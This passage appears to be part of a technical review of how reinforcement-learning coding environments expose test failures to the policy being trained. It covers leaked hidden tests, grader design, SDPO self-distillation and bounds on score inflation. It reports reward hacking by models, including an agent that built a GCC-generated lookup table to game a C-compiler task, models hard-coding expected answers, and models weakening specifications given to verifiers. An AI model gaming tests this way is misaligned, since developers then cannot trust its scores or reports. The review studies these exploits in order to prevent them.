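The training program uses this score to rank attempts, and the policy never sees it during the episode. Mehta and colleagues compare eight attempts at each task, much as GRPO does, so a group with identical rewards provides no training signal. If each attempt has a 10% chance of complete success, all eight fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A pass-or-fail reward would give no signal for those groups, but partial credit can still separate a near miss from a poor attempt.

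Choubey and colleagues reveal part of the grader to the policy through a tool called `dev_lint`, which checks a page against a rotating subset of the design measures at relaxed thresholds. The hidden graders apply all the accepted measures at the thresholds set for each task, and model judges score other qualities. These graders run on a separate service that the policy can't reach. The policy can also request a description of the rendered page, which includes heading sizes and overflowing text but no assessment of whether the design is good.

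To detect overfitting, the researchers track the gap between visible and hidden scores on the measures common to both. The gap reached 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tasks like those in training, which they attribute to the tool being visible throughout training. They propose changing the subset with every pass through the training data, so their own runs apparently rotated it less often or less regularly.

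Ma and colleagues give the model access to the grader's feedback throughout the episode. The grader is a program verifier, which tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. In each of up to 20 turns, the model can run the verifier and see the type and location of each step the verifier couldn't prove. The model can also submit repeatedly, with a score and feedback each time, and its best submission counts.

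With ordinary tests, this arrangement would encourage special-casing. A proof covers all inputs, so the policy has no short list of expected outputs to copy. It can still cheat by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what should be proved, but a separate audit penalises both. When the policy writes only the proof, the researchers also turn steps from a reference proof into checks that are hidden from the policy but count towards the reward.

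### What environments reveal by accident

A builder who means to hide the grading tests from the model can still reveal them. The company General Reasoning had this problem while training Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model that works as a team of agents, on 147 environments, 48 of them for software. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026, *Avalon-M1*) audited the training records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. Their checks included searching the feedback for text that looked like a reference answer, and they confirmed every finding in the raw logs.

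The most widespread problem was that environments revealed an answer, a scoring rubric or the names of hidden tests to the model. Zarov and colleagues merged fixes for such leaks in 60 environment repositories. Across all kinds of problems, they merged 305 fixes in 114 repositories. Some of the 60 repositories are unrelated to coding, and a fix doesn't imply that the model had exploited the leak.

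The leaks usually came through the feedback text, through metadata attached to a tool's result, or through error messages that the agent saw so that it could try again. An invented example shows how this can happen. After the first edit to `highest`, the grader might produce this record:

```
{"correct": false, "score": 0.25,
 "tests": {"test_empty_tuple": "failed",
           "test_all_negative": "failed",
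           "test_one_negative": "failed",
           "test_two_positive": "passed"}}
```

The builder wants the list of tests for the logs. But if the code that connects the grader to the model turns the whole record into text, the model's input includes the name `test_all_negative`, which identifies the case it missed. If the grader crashes while comparing two values, its error message may also show the model the expected one.

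SWE-rebench V2, a public collection of repository tasks, had a leak of this kind because it listed each hidden test's name and status after every failed submission. Zarov and colleagues changed the results to report only correctness, scores and counts. For `highest`, the results would then show that the code was incorrect and had passed one of four tests.

The count still reveals more than a pass/fail verdict, because an agent that can submit again could use it to find out whether an edit helped, even without test names. Some environments also graded repeat submissions, which was a problem in itself. A new release of the shared software fixed this for 48 environments with a latch that prevents regrading within a session.

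Hidden tests can also leak if their files are stored where the agent can find them, as they were in several environments. These environments now copy the tests into a randomly named directory when the agent submits and delete them afterwards. They keep reference answers on a server outside the sandbox.

Clean feedback doesn't protect tests with public inputs if the agent can get the answers another way. In a task to write a C compiler, the sandbox contained the test programs and GCC, which the task required for assembling and linking. One agent ran GCC on the programs and stored the outputs in a table, much as Codex did in SpecBench. To catch such tables, the environment graded on copies with different variable names and spacing, but the agent had removed those details before building its table. The table matched all 518 altered programs, and the agent scored 1,247, compared with 289 for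 the best legitimate compiler. Deeper rewrites of the test programs raised the table's failure rate to 98.6%, and Zarov and colleagues recommend generating new programs for every build.

### What model reports disclose

Recent reports on large open-weight models describe at length how developers keep solutions away from the policy, but contain much less about what the policy sees after a test fails.

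*IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes a model with 320 billion parameters, comes closest to answering this. During reinforcement learning, the policy sees public instructions, tools and execution feedback, but not reference solutions or hidden checks. The paper's description of training doesn't specify which tests the policy can run or how much of their output it sees. The model trains in several versions of Claude Code and Codex, so the output's format probably varies with the scaffold.

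The description of the coding tasks in *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, 2026) doesn't state what the policy sees when a test fails. The paper does explain how the developers check the tests. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and a second agent judges the solutions and looks for disagreements with the test results. The developers also delete build logs and old grader output from the sandbox, and use a "hack agent" to search for remaining leaks.

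The same report gives more detail about its cybersecurity tasks, in which the policy must find an input that triggers a known bug. The task description names the fault type and the function where the crash must occur, and the grader checks the fault type and the crash location. The policy also gets the compiled program, so it can run an input and compare any crash with the description before it submits.

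MiMo-V2.6's developers kept searching for leaks until the hack agent could no longer find an exploit. Yet Zarov and colleagues found the finished implementation still on the main Git branch in 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks. The developers may have used different tasks, or different versions of these tasks, in training.

*GLM-5* (2026) describes a pipeline that builds environments from real GitHub issues and extracts the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, but it doesn't describe the feedback the model receives. None of the three accounts of coding environments includes a sample failure message, so readers can't tell whether these models trained on verdicts, test names or full tracebacks.

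### What a report should state

Similar omissions make it hard to compare systems that repair code. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair*, propose describing each repair task as

T = (E, I, L, A, Ω, V).

E is the environment, including files the system may not read, and I is the information it starts with. L is who locates the fault, A is the set of permitted actions, and Ω is what each action returns. V is the final check, which only the evaluator can use. A test can therefore exist in E without appearing in I or in anything an action returns.

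They recommend reporting how detailed the feedback is, which tests the system can identify, how many rounds it gets, and whether the feedback comes from public or hidden tests. They recommend this because test output helps the system choose its next edit, so two studies with the same bugs and the same final tests may involve different tasks. ThinkRepair, for example, has one setting that adds test results to the conversation and another that doesn't. Such differences are acceptable when comparing complete systems, but not when claiming that one model is better than another.

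Dai and colleagues examined ten settings from seven studies. Six settings explicitly returned execution or tool output for use in later decisions. For six settings, the studies didn't make clear which files the system could read, and for four they gave no common resource limit. The researchers marked missing information as unclear rather than assuming a likely default. They had chosen studies that reported enough detail to classify, so these counts may understate how often other studies omit such information.

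Their scheme covers evaluations, which have a final check but no reward. A description of a training environment would also need to state which tests set the reward and whether partial success earns credit. For the competition problems in the exploration runs of *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, a short description could read: "The model gets 24 graded attempts. Feedback comes from the public tests but not the private ones, and shows one error or up to two wrong answers with inputs and expected outputs, in at most 2,000 characters. The reward is 1 for passing all public tests and 0 otherwise."

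## How much failure detail should a reward environment reveal?

The environment can show a failure message to the policy during the episode, so that the policy can use it in its next edit. Alternatively, the training program can use the message only after the episode, to decide how to change the model's weights. A builder therefore has to decide whether the policy sees the failure detail, as well as how much detail to include.

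### Why detail might help

More detailed failure messages could help more episodes earn a reward, leaving GRPO with fewer groups that give no training signal because every attempt fails. If a model solves a hard task in 2% of its attempts, all eight attempts in a group fail 85% of the time. If a failure message lets the model repair one failed program in ten, an episode with one repair attempt succeeds 11.8% of the time, and all eight episodes fail 37% of the time. A second try without any message would reduce the 85% only to 72%.

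Partial credit is another remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a reward for the share of tests passed with a pass-or-fail reward. The partial-credit reward gave a training signal more often but didn't reliably produce better models, because a program that passes more tests isn't necessarily closer to a correct one. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), where a model builds applications to a list of requirements, replacing an all-or-nothing reward with a graded one raised the pass rate from 27.00% to 33.00%.

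A message can also show which part of a failed program was wrong, which a reward of zero can't do. In the first edit to `highest`, the only mistake was `best = 0`, but GRPO would make the correct loop less likely too. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* used a diagnosis of each failure to set how strongly training adjusted each token. This raised the pass rate again, from 33.00% to 41.25%, with the graded reward unchanged.

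Deployed agents usually see the full output of their tests. A policy that saw only "fail" in training would have no practice reading tracebacks. RLEF's 8B model barely improved when it trained without failure messages, and a newer experiment suggests that practice reading test output also matters for work in repositories.

*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu et al., 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,518 repository tasks. When a patch failed, the environment restored the original repository and started a second attempt with the failed patch and test output in the prompt. Each attempt kept its own reward, so a failed attempt earned no credit from a later success. The table compares this method with ordinary GRPO on SWE-bench Verified, where the model again saw the failed patch and test output on its second attempt.

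| Model | Resolved at first attempt | Resolved within two attempts | First failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| After GRPO | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| After FC-SWE | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% |

Liufu and colleagues also had each model use its second attempt to write a fresh patch without feedback. The untrained model and the GRPO model did better this way than when they saw the failure. Only the FC-SWE model did better with feedback. This fits the results on short programs, where models often gained nothing from reading a failure until they had trained on revising.

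### The model as its own teacher

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation), which gives the failure detail to the training program. The model first writes code without any feedback, and a harness runs it on the tests. The same model then gets a second prompt containing the problem, the failure message and, if another attempt succeeded, the correct code from that attempt.

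The model doesn't write a new program at this point. It goes through the original one token by token and works out how likely it would be to write each possible next token now that it has seen the message. In this role it is called the self-teacher. Training then moves the model's ordinary predictions, made without the message, towards the self-teacher's. For problem x, feedback f and the tokens y₁ … y_(t−1) written so far, the advantage of writing token v next is

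A(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y₁ … y_(t−1)) / π(v | x, y₁ … y_(t−1)) ],

where π is the probability the model gives to v.

In the line `best = 0` again, suppose the model originally gave `0` a probability of 0.60 and `scores`, the start of `scores[0]`, a probability of 0.20. After it reads that `highest([-5, -2])` returned 0 instead of −2, these become 0.15 and 0.50. The advantages are log(0.15/0.60) = −1.39 for `0` and log(0.50/0.20) = 0.92 for `scores`. Training therefore shifts probability from the wrong token to the right one. It barely changes the probabilities of the tokens in the loop, because the message gives the model no reason to change them.

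On 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems, SDPO raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated programs. The models wrote these programs without seeing any feedback, so the gain doesn't depend on seeing test failures at the time of use.

SDPO works less well for weak models, which are poor at explaining their own mistakes. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

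### How much of SDPO's gain comes from the detail?

SDPO and GRPO use different information, and they also assign credit differently. SDPO gives each token its own advantage, while GRPO gives the whole program one. To separate these effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages into a single number per program. This version still beat GRPO, though by less than full SDPO did, so the information helped even without per-token credit.

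But that information included correct programs as well as failure messages. In another experiment, the researchers varied what the self-teacher saw.

| What the self-teacher saw | Its accuracy before training | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct program from another attempt | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed program | 39.3% | 44.5% |

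Adding test output to the correct program raised the trained model's accuracy by 5.7 points, although it didn't change the self-teacher's own accuracy. The gain probably comes from problems the model hasn't solved yet, where it has no correct program to learn from but can learn from the test output. Putting the failed program in the prompt lowered the score. It also made the programs the self-teacher wrote more likely to produce the same test output as the failed attempt (30.0% of the time, up from 10.1%), which looks like the anchoring that Verma found.

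None of these versions showed the self-teacher only a verdict, so the 5.7 points measure the value of having test output at all. A shorter message might have done nearly as well.

The tests also leave some doubt about the main result. The failure messages list inputs, outputs and expected values from the public tests, which are a random half of the private tests used for the final score. The model also apparently trained on the same 131 problems it was scored on. Special-casing can't explain the gain, because a program that stored the public answers would fail the other half of the private tests. But the experiment is better evidence that failure detail helps a model master a given set of problems than that it helps on new ones.

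In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation for mathematics, Robert and Qader (2026) also warn that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models. They therefore recommend a control with irrelevant information and a replication in another model family. SDPO's coding experiments used only Qwen models.

The case for learning from failures is stronger on problems where a pass-or-fail reward would give no signal. Hübotter and colleagues picked nine problems that Qwen3 8B almost never solved, even in 64 attempts, and used SDPO to train the model on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for fresh attempts by the unchanged model and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept past feedback in the prompt. The self-teacher could solve almost none of these problems at the start, so the model must have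 improved through partial corrections. However, SDPO needed fewer attempts on average for five of the nine problems and more for the other four.

### What a policy might learn instead

When one test supplies both the feedback and the reward, copying an expected value from the failure message earns the same reward as solving the problem. Even a policy that doesn't copy values may focus on the cases in the messages and stop when they pass. This happened when agents given TestPrune's selected tests missed the original bug.

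A policy may also learn to rely on feedback that it won't have once deployed. If a later repair earns full reward, the reward does little to favor a correct first draft. RLEF's 8B model got slightly worse at writing independent programs, and one multi-turn version of GRPO in *MURPHY* made Qwen3-1.7B's first programs worse. But the FC-SWE model's first attempts improved, perhaps because a failed first patch always kept its reward of zero. This reliance therefore seems to depend on the reward at least as much as on the feedback message.

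SDPO avoids that problem, since its policy receives no feedback during an episode, but it has a related one. The self-teacher has information that the student lacks, and the student may not be able to learn behavior that depends on it. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a small example. A student must write a string of T zeros and ones that are all the same, and it initially chooses each digit at random. With T = 10, it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher is given the last digit of the student's string in advance and recommends that digit in every position, so the teacher itself would always succeed. But the student can't predict its last digit from the earlier ones. Over many strings, the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often, so the student keeps choosing at random.

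With real messages, the student may learn to guess the message's contents from the problem, which is worse than learning nothing. *DemoPSD* (2026) argues that SDPO's useful corrections dominate early in training and that this leakage dominates later. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) adds that the leakage can reinforce itself because the teacher and student share weights. As the model gets better at exploiting the extra information in its role as teacher, it gives the student increasingly strong corrections of the wrong kind, until training collapses.

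These arguments are mainly theoretical, and the experimental results are mixed. When Hübotter and colleagues let the self-teacher change freely along with the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. When the self-teacher stayed fixed or changed slowly, accuracy reached 49% to 51%. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) looked for leaked information in a trained student's behaviour on TauBench, a test of tool-using agents, and found no increase during training.

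Distillation may be harder in long episodes. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, trained agents to fix real compilation errors and tried two forms of distillation from hints that the agent would see only in training. Both did worse than their GRPO baseline. One agent tended to finish too early, and the other became worse at using its tools. They suggest that few tokens in a long episode matter much, so spreading the signal over every token dilutes it. This isn't a direct test of SDPO, because they added the distillation as a penalty to GRPO's reward and used hints instead of test output.

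### How far can feedback inflate a score?

Gallego gives a bound on how far a score can rise without any real improvement. Consider a search that repeatedly tries programs on the same N test instances, chosen at random, and receives k bits of feedback in total. Let B be the range of possible scores and β the chance of error that we are willing to accept. The possible inflation is then of order

B√((k + ln(1/β)) / N).

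With scores from 0 to 1, 100 test instances and β = 0.05, this comes to about 0.20 for one bit of feedback and 0.48 for 20 bits. The exact version of the theorem has smaller constants and gives 0.15 and 0.30.

The bound comes from counting programs. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form about a million different sequences, and the search could end with a different program for each. Any one of those programs is unlikely to get a very lucky score on 100 instances, but out of a million, some probably will. More feedback makes the measured score less reliable because it allows more possible programs. Adding test instances makes a very lucky score less likely.

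A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit, the number of tests passed out of 100 carries at most 6.7, and a 2,000-character message can carry thousands. In this example, the exact bound on score inflation exceeds 1 at about 280 bits. Beyond that point the bound is uninformative, because the whole scale is only 1 and no score can be inflated by more than that.

But losing a guarantee doesn't prove that overfitting will happen. The bound covers the worst case, where a search uses every bit to overfit. Most of a traceback is file names and line numbers, and an agent that learns from it that `best` has a bad starting value has used the information to write better code. The bound doesn't depend on what the message contains, so it is the same for this agent as for one that copies answers.

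Feedback can be harmful even when it reveals only a few bits. Gallego also proves that one-bit comparisons are enough for an attack if a program can recognise what kind of input it has received. In one example, 12 kinds of input are equally common in general, but a random pool of 48 test inputs contains more of some kinds than others. The search sorts the kinds into six pairs and uses one comparison per pair to find which kind is more common in the pool. It then builds a program that does well on the more common kind in each pair and equally badly on the other. In simulation, this raised the measured score by about 14 points out of 100 without changing the program's true score.

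Even if the policy never sees a message from the grading tests, it still learns from their results during training, because the reward shapes its weights over thousands of episodes. Hiding the messages stops the policy from copying answers from them within an episode, but a trustworthy final score still requires tasks not used in training.

### Removing a hint from the task

Gallego's redaction experiment shows what can happen when a model knows the hidden test in advance. He reran three models on the three GPU-kernel tasks whose descriptions had disclosed the hidden configuration, once with the original description and once with the disclosure removed, for 18 runs in total.

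When models were told about the hidden configuration, four of the nine winning kernels contained special code for it, but the same four model-task pairs produced no such code without the disclosure. One other kernel, by GPT-5.5, covered the hidden configuration without being told about it. That configuration was a standard size in cryptography, and the kernel handled every size it covered equally well.

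The disclosure mattered most on a task where the hidden configuration required different arithmetic. GPT-5.5's kernel ran 2.31 times as fast as the original on that configuration when the description disclosed it, but only 0.68 times as fast when it didn't. The apparent success with the disclosure had come from code written for the hidden test. Overall, though, seven of nine kernels passed on the hidden configuration with the disclosure and eight of nine without it. The other two models failed on the same arithmetic task with the disclosure and succeeded without it, so results from single runs vary a lot.

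Gallego removed information from the task description, left the failure messages unchanged, and didn't train the models. The experiment is therefore evidence that models will use the test configuration if they know it, but it doesn't measure the effect of adding detail to failure messages.

### A verdict without the details

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried the opposite approach in *BACKENDFORGE* and gave an agent only verdicts from the grading tests. Each of their 56 tasks asks for a working web service, such as an online shop's order system, from a detailed specification. The agent solves a task only if its service passes every test, and there are about 140 tests per task.

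In the standard setting, the agent received no results from these tests. In a second setting, it could call a tool that built the service, ran all the grading tests and returned "pass" or "fail", along with the stage that had failed (building, starting or testing the service). The tool did not reveal which tests had failed or why. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 2 of the 56 tasks without the tool and 7 with it, including the original two.

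If the tool had made no difference, five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about 3% of the time, or 6% counting both directions. The agent had no expected values to copy, so special-casing is an unlikely explanation. But the "fail" verdict may have helped mainly by stopping the agent from submitting too soon. Guo and colleagues didn't compare the tool with an equal amount of extra work, or with fresh attempts filtered by the same verdict.

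The other 49 tasks show that a pass/fail verdict does little to help an agent that has run out of ideas. On one of them, the agent received its ninth "fail", noted that it had tried everything it could think of, and submitted the service anyway, even though it was allowed more calls.

### Four ways to report one failure

The options are easier to compare on the `highest` task. The agent has just made its first edit, which starts `best` at 0. The visible tests check `[3, 9, 4]` and `[]`, and the four separate grading tests check an empty tuple, `[-5, -2]`, `(-7,)` and `(2, 8)`. The reward is 1 if all four grading tests pass and 0 otherwise.

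| What the environment reveals | What the agent sees after the first edit | How the episode could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Nothing | The agent submits the edit as it is |
| Verdicts from the grading tests | "fail" | The agent fixes empty inputs, sees "fail" again and can't find the other fault |
| Full detail on separate visible tests | `highest([])` returned 0, expected `None` | The agent fixes empty inputs, sees both tests pass and submits |
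| Full detail on the grading tests | Three wrong outputs, with the expected values `None`, −2 and −7 | The agent stores the three answers and leaves `best = 0` in place |

In the first three cases, the faulty program earns nothing, so training discourages it. In the last case, the program with stored answers earns full reward, even though `highest([-1])` would still return 0.

Withholding all feedback is simple, and it may do little harm on tasks the model can already handle. Fresh attempts often matched repair on short programs, and Lin and colleagues' commercial agents resolved almost as many issues when they couldn't run tests. But a policy can't learn to use feedback it never receives. The agents in *Building to the Test* also left out dozens of required behaviours when they couldn't access the tests.

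The BackendForge result favours giving the agent verdicts from the grading tests, particularly on a large task with a detailed specification, where the agent can look up what it might have missed. Hiding the contents of the tests also nearly eliminated successful cheating in ImpossibleBench. However, more than half of the newly passing patches in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment still overfitted when the model saw only whether the test had passed. A builder can also limit the number of test calls, so that the policy learns less about the tests by trial and error.

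Training experiments give the best support to showing full failure detail on visible tests that are separate from the grading tests. RLEF taught models to revise with feedback from public tests only. In the Cobalt experiments, a model trained with correct hidden tests even learned to distrust wrong visible ones. *ExecCritic* follows this approach only partly, because its feedback comes from one of the official tests. The weakness of separate visible tests is that they may leave something out. For `highest`, the remedy would be to add a visible test with negative numbers and keep different negative numbers for grading.

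Showing full detail on the grading tests gives the policy the most help. FC-SWE and *MURPHY* both improved their models using the same tests for feedback and reward, so doing this doesn't always lead to copying. But neither study compared it with using separate tests for each, and a capable policy can exploit a fixed list of inputs and answers, as agents did when they built lookup tables for C compilers. Full detail is safer where there is nothing useful to copy, as with Ma and colleagues' program verifier.

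For most coding environments, the evidence favours giving the agent full failure detail on visible tests and basing the reward on separate hidden tests. On large tasks, revealing a few pass/fail results from the hidden tests may also help.

### An experiment that varies only the detail

That conclusion is about which tests' results the policy should see. There is much less evidence on whether it should see a verdict, a pair of values or a full trace.

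FC-SWE comes closest to testing how much failure detail to reveal during training. Liufu and colleagues trained one version whose second attempts began without the failed patch or the test output, and they report that including both improved recovery beyond the benefit of an extra attempt. In a separate comparison without further training, adding test output to the failed patch also helped. But the training comparison removed the patch and the output together, so it can't isolate the effect of the output. It also can't show how much failure detail helps when hidden tests determine the reward, because the tests that produced the output also determined the reward.

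A cleaner experiment would train several copies of one model on the same repository tasks with the same visible tests. After a failure, one copy would receive only a verdict, another the input, expected value and actual value, a third the test runner's full output, and a fourth the full output plus an execution trace. Only hidden tests would set the reward, and they would cover parts of the requirement that the visible tests leave out. All the copies would get the same number of test runs and the same token budget.

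Two more copies would serve as controls. One would receive messages as long as the detailed ones but with no information about the failure, like İşcan's placebo, because prompt length alone can change a model's behaviour. The other would use its budget for independent attempts without feedback.

The researchers would then evaluate every copy on new tasks at every level of detail, including none. If a copy trained on full output did well with full output but worse than the others without it, it would have learned to rely on the detail. If it instead did better even without feedback, as the FC-SWE model did on its first attempts, training with detail would have improved its programming in general. The researchers should report visible and hidden pass rates for each copy and read a sample of the code for special-casing. They should also include some wrong visible tests, because a detailed message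 makes it easier for a model to write code that matches a wrong expected value.

The differences may be small. If two copies attempt the same 500 tasks and their results differ on 50, the 95% margin of error for the difference in their success rates is about 2.8 percentage points, roughly the size of FC-SWE's gain on first attempts. Each level of detail would also need several training runs, since two runs with identical feedback can produce noticeably different models.
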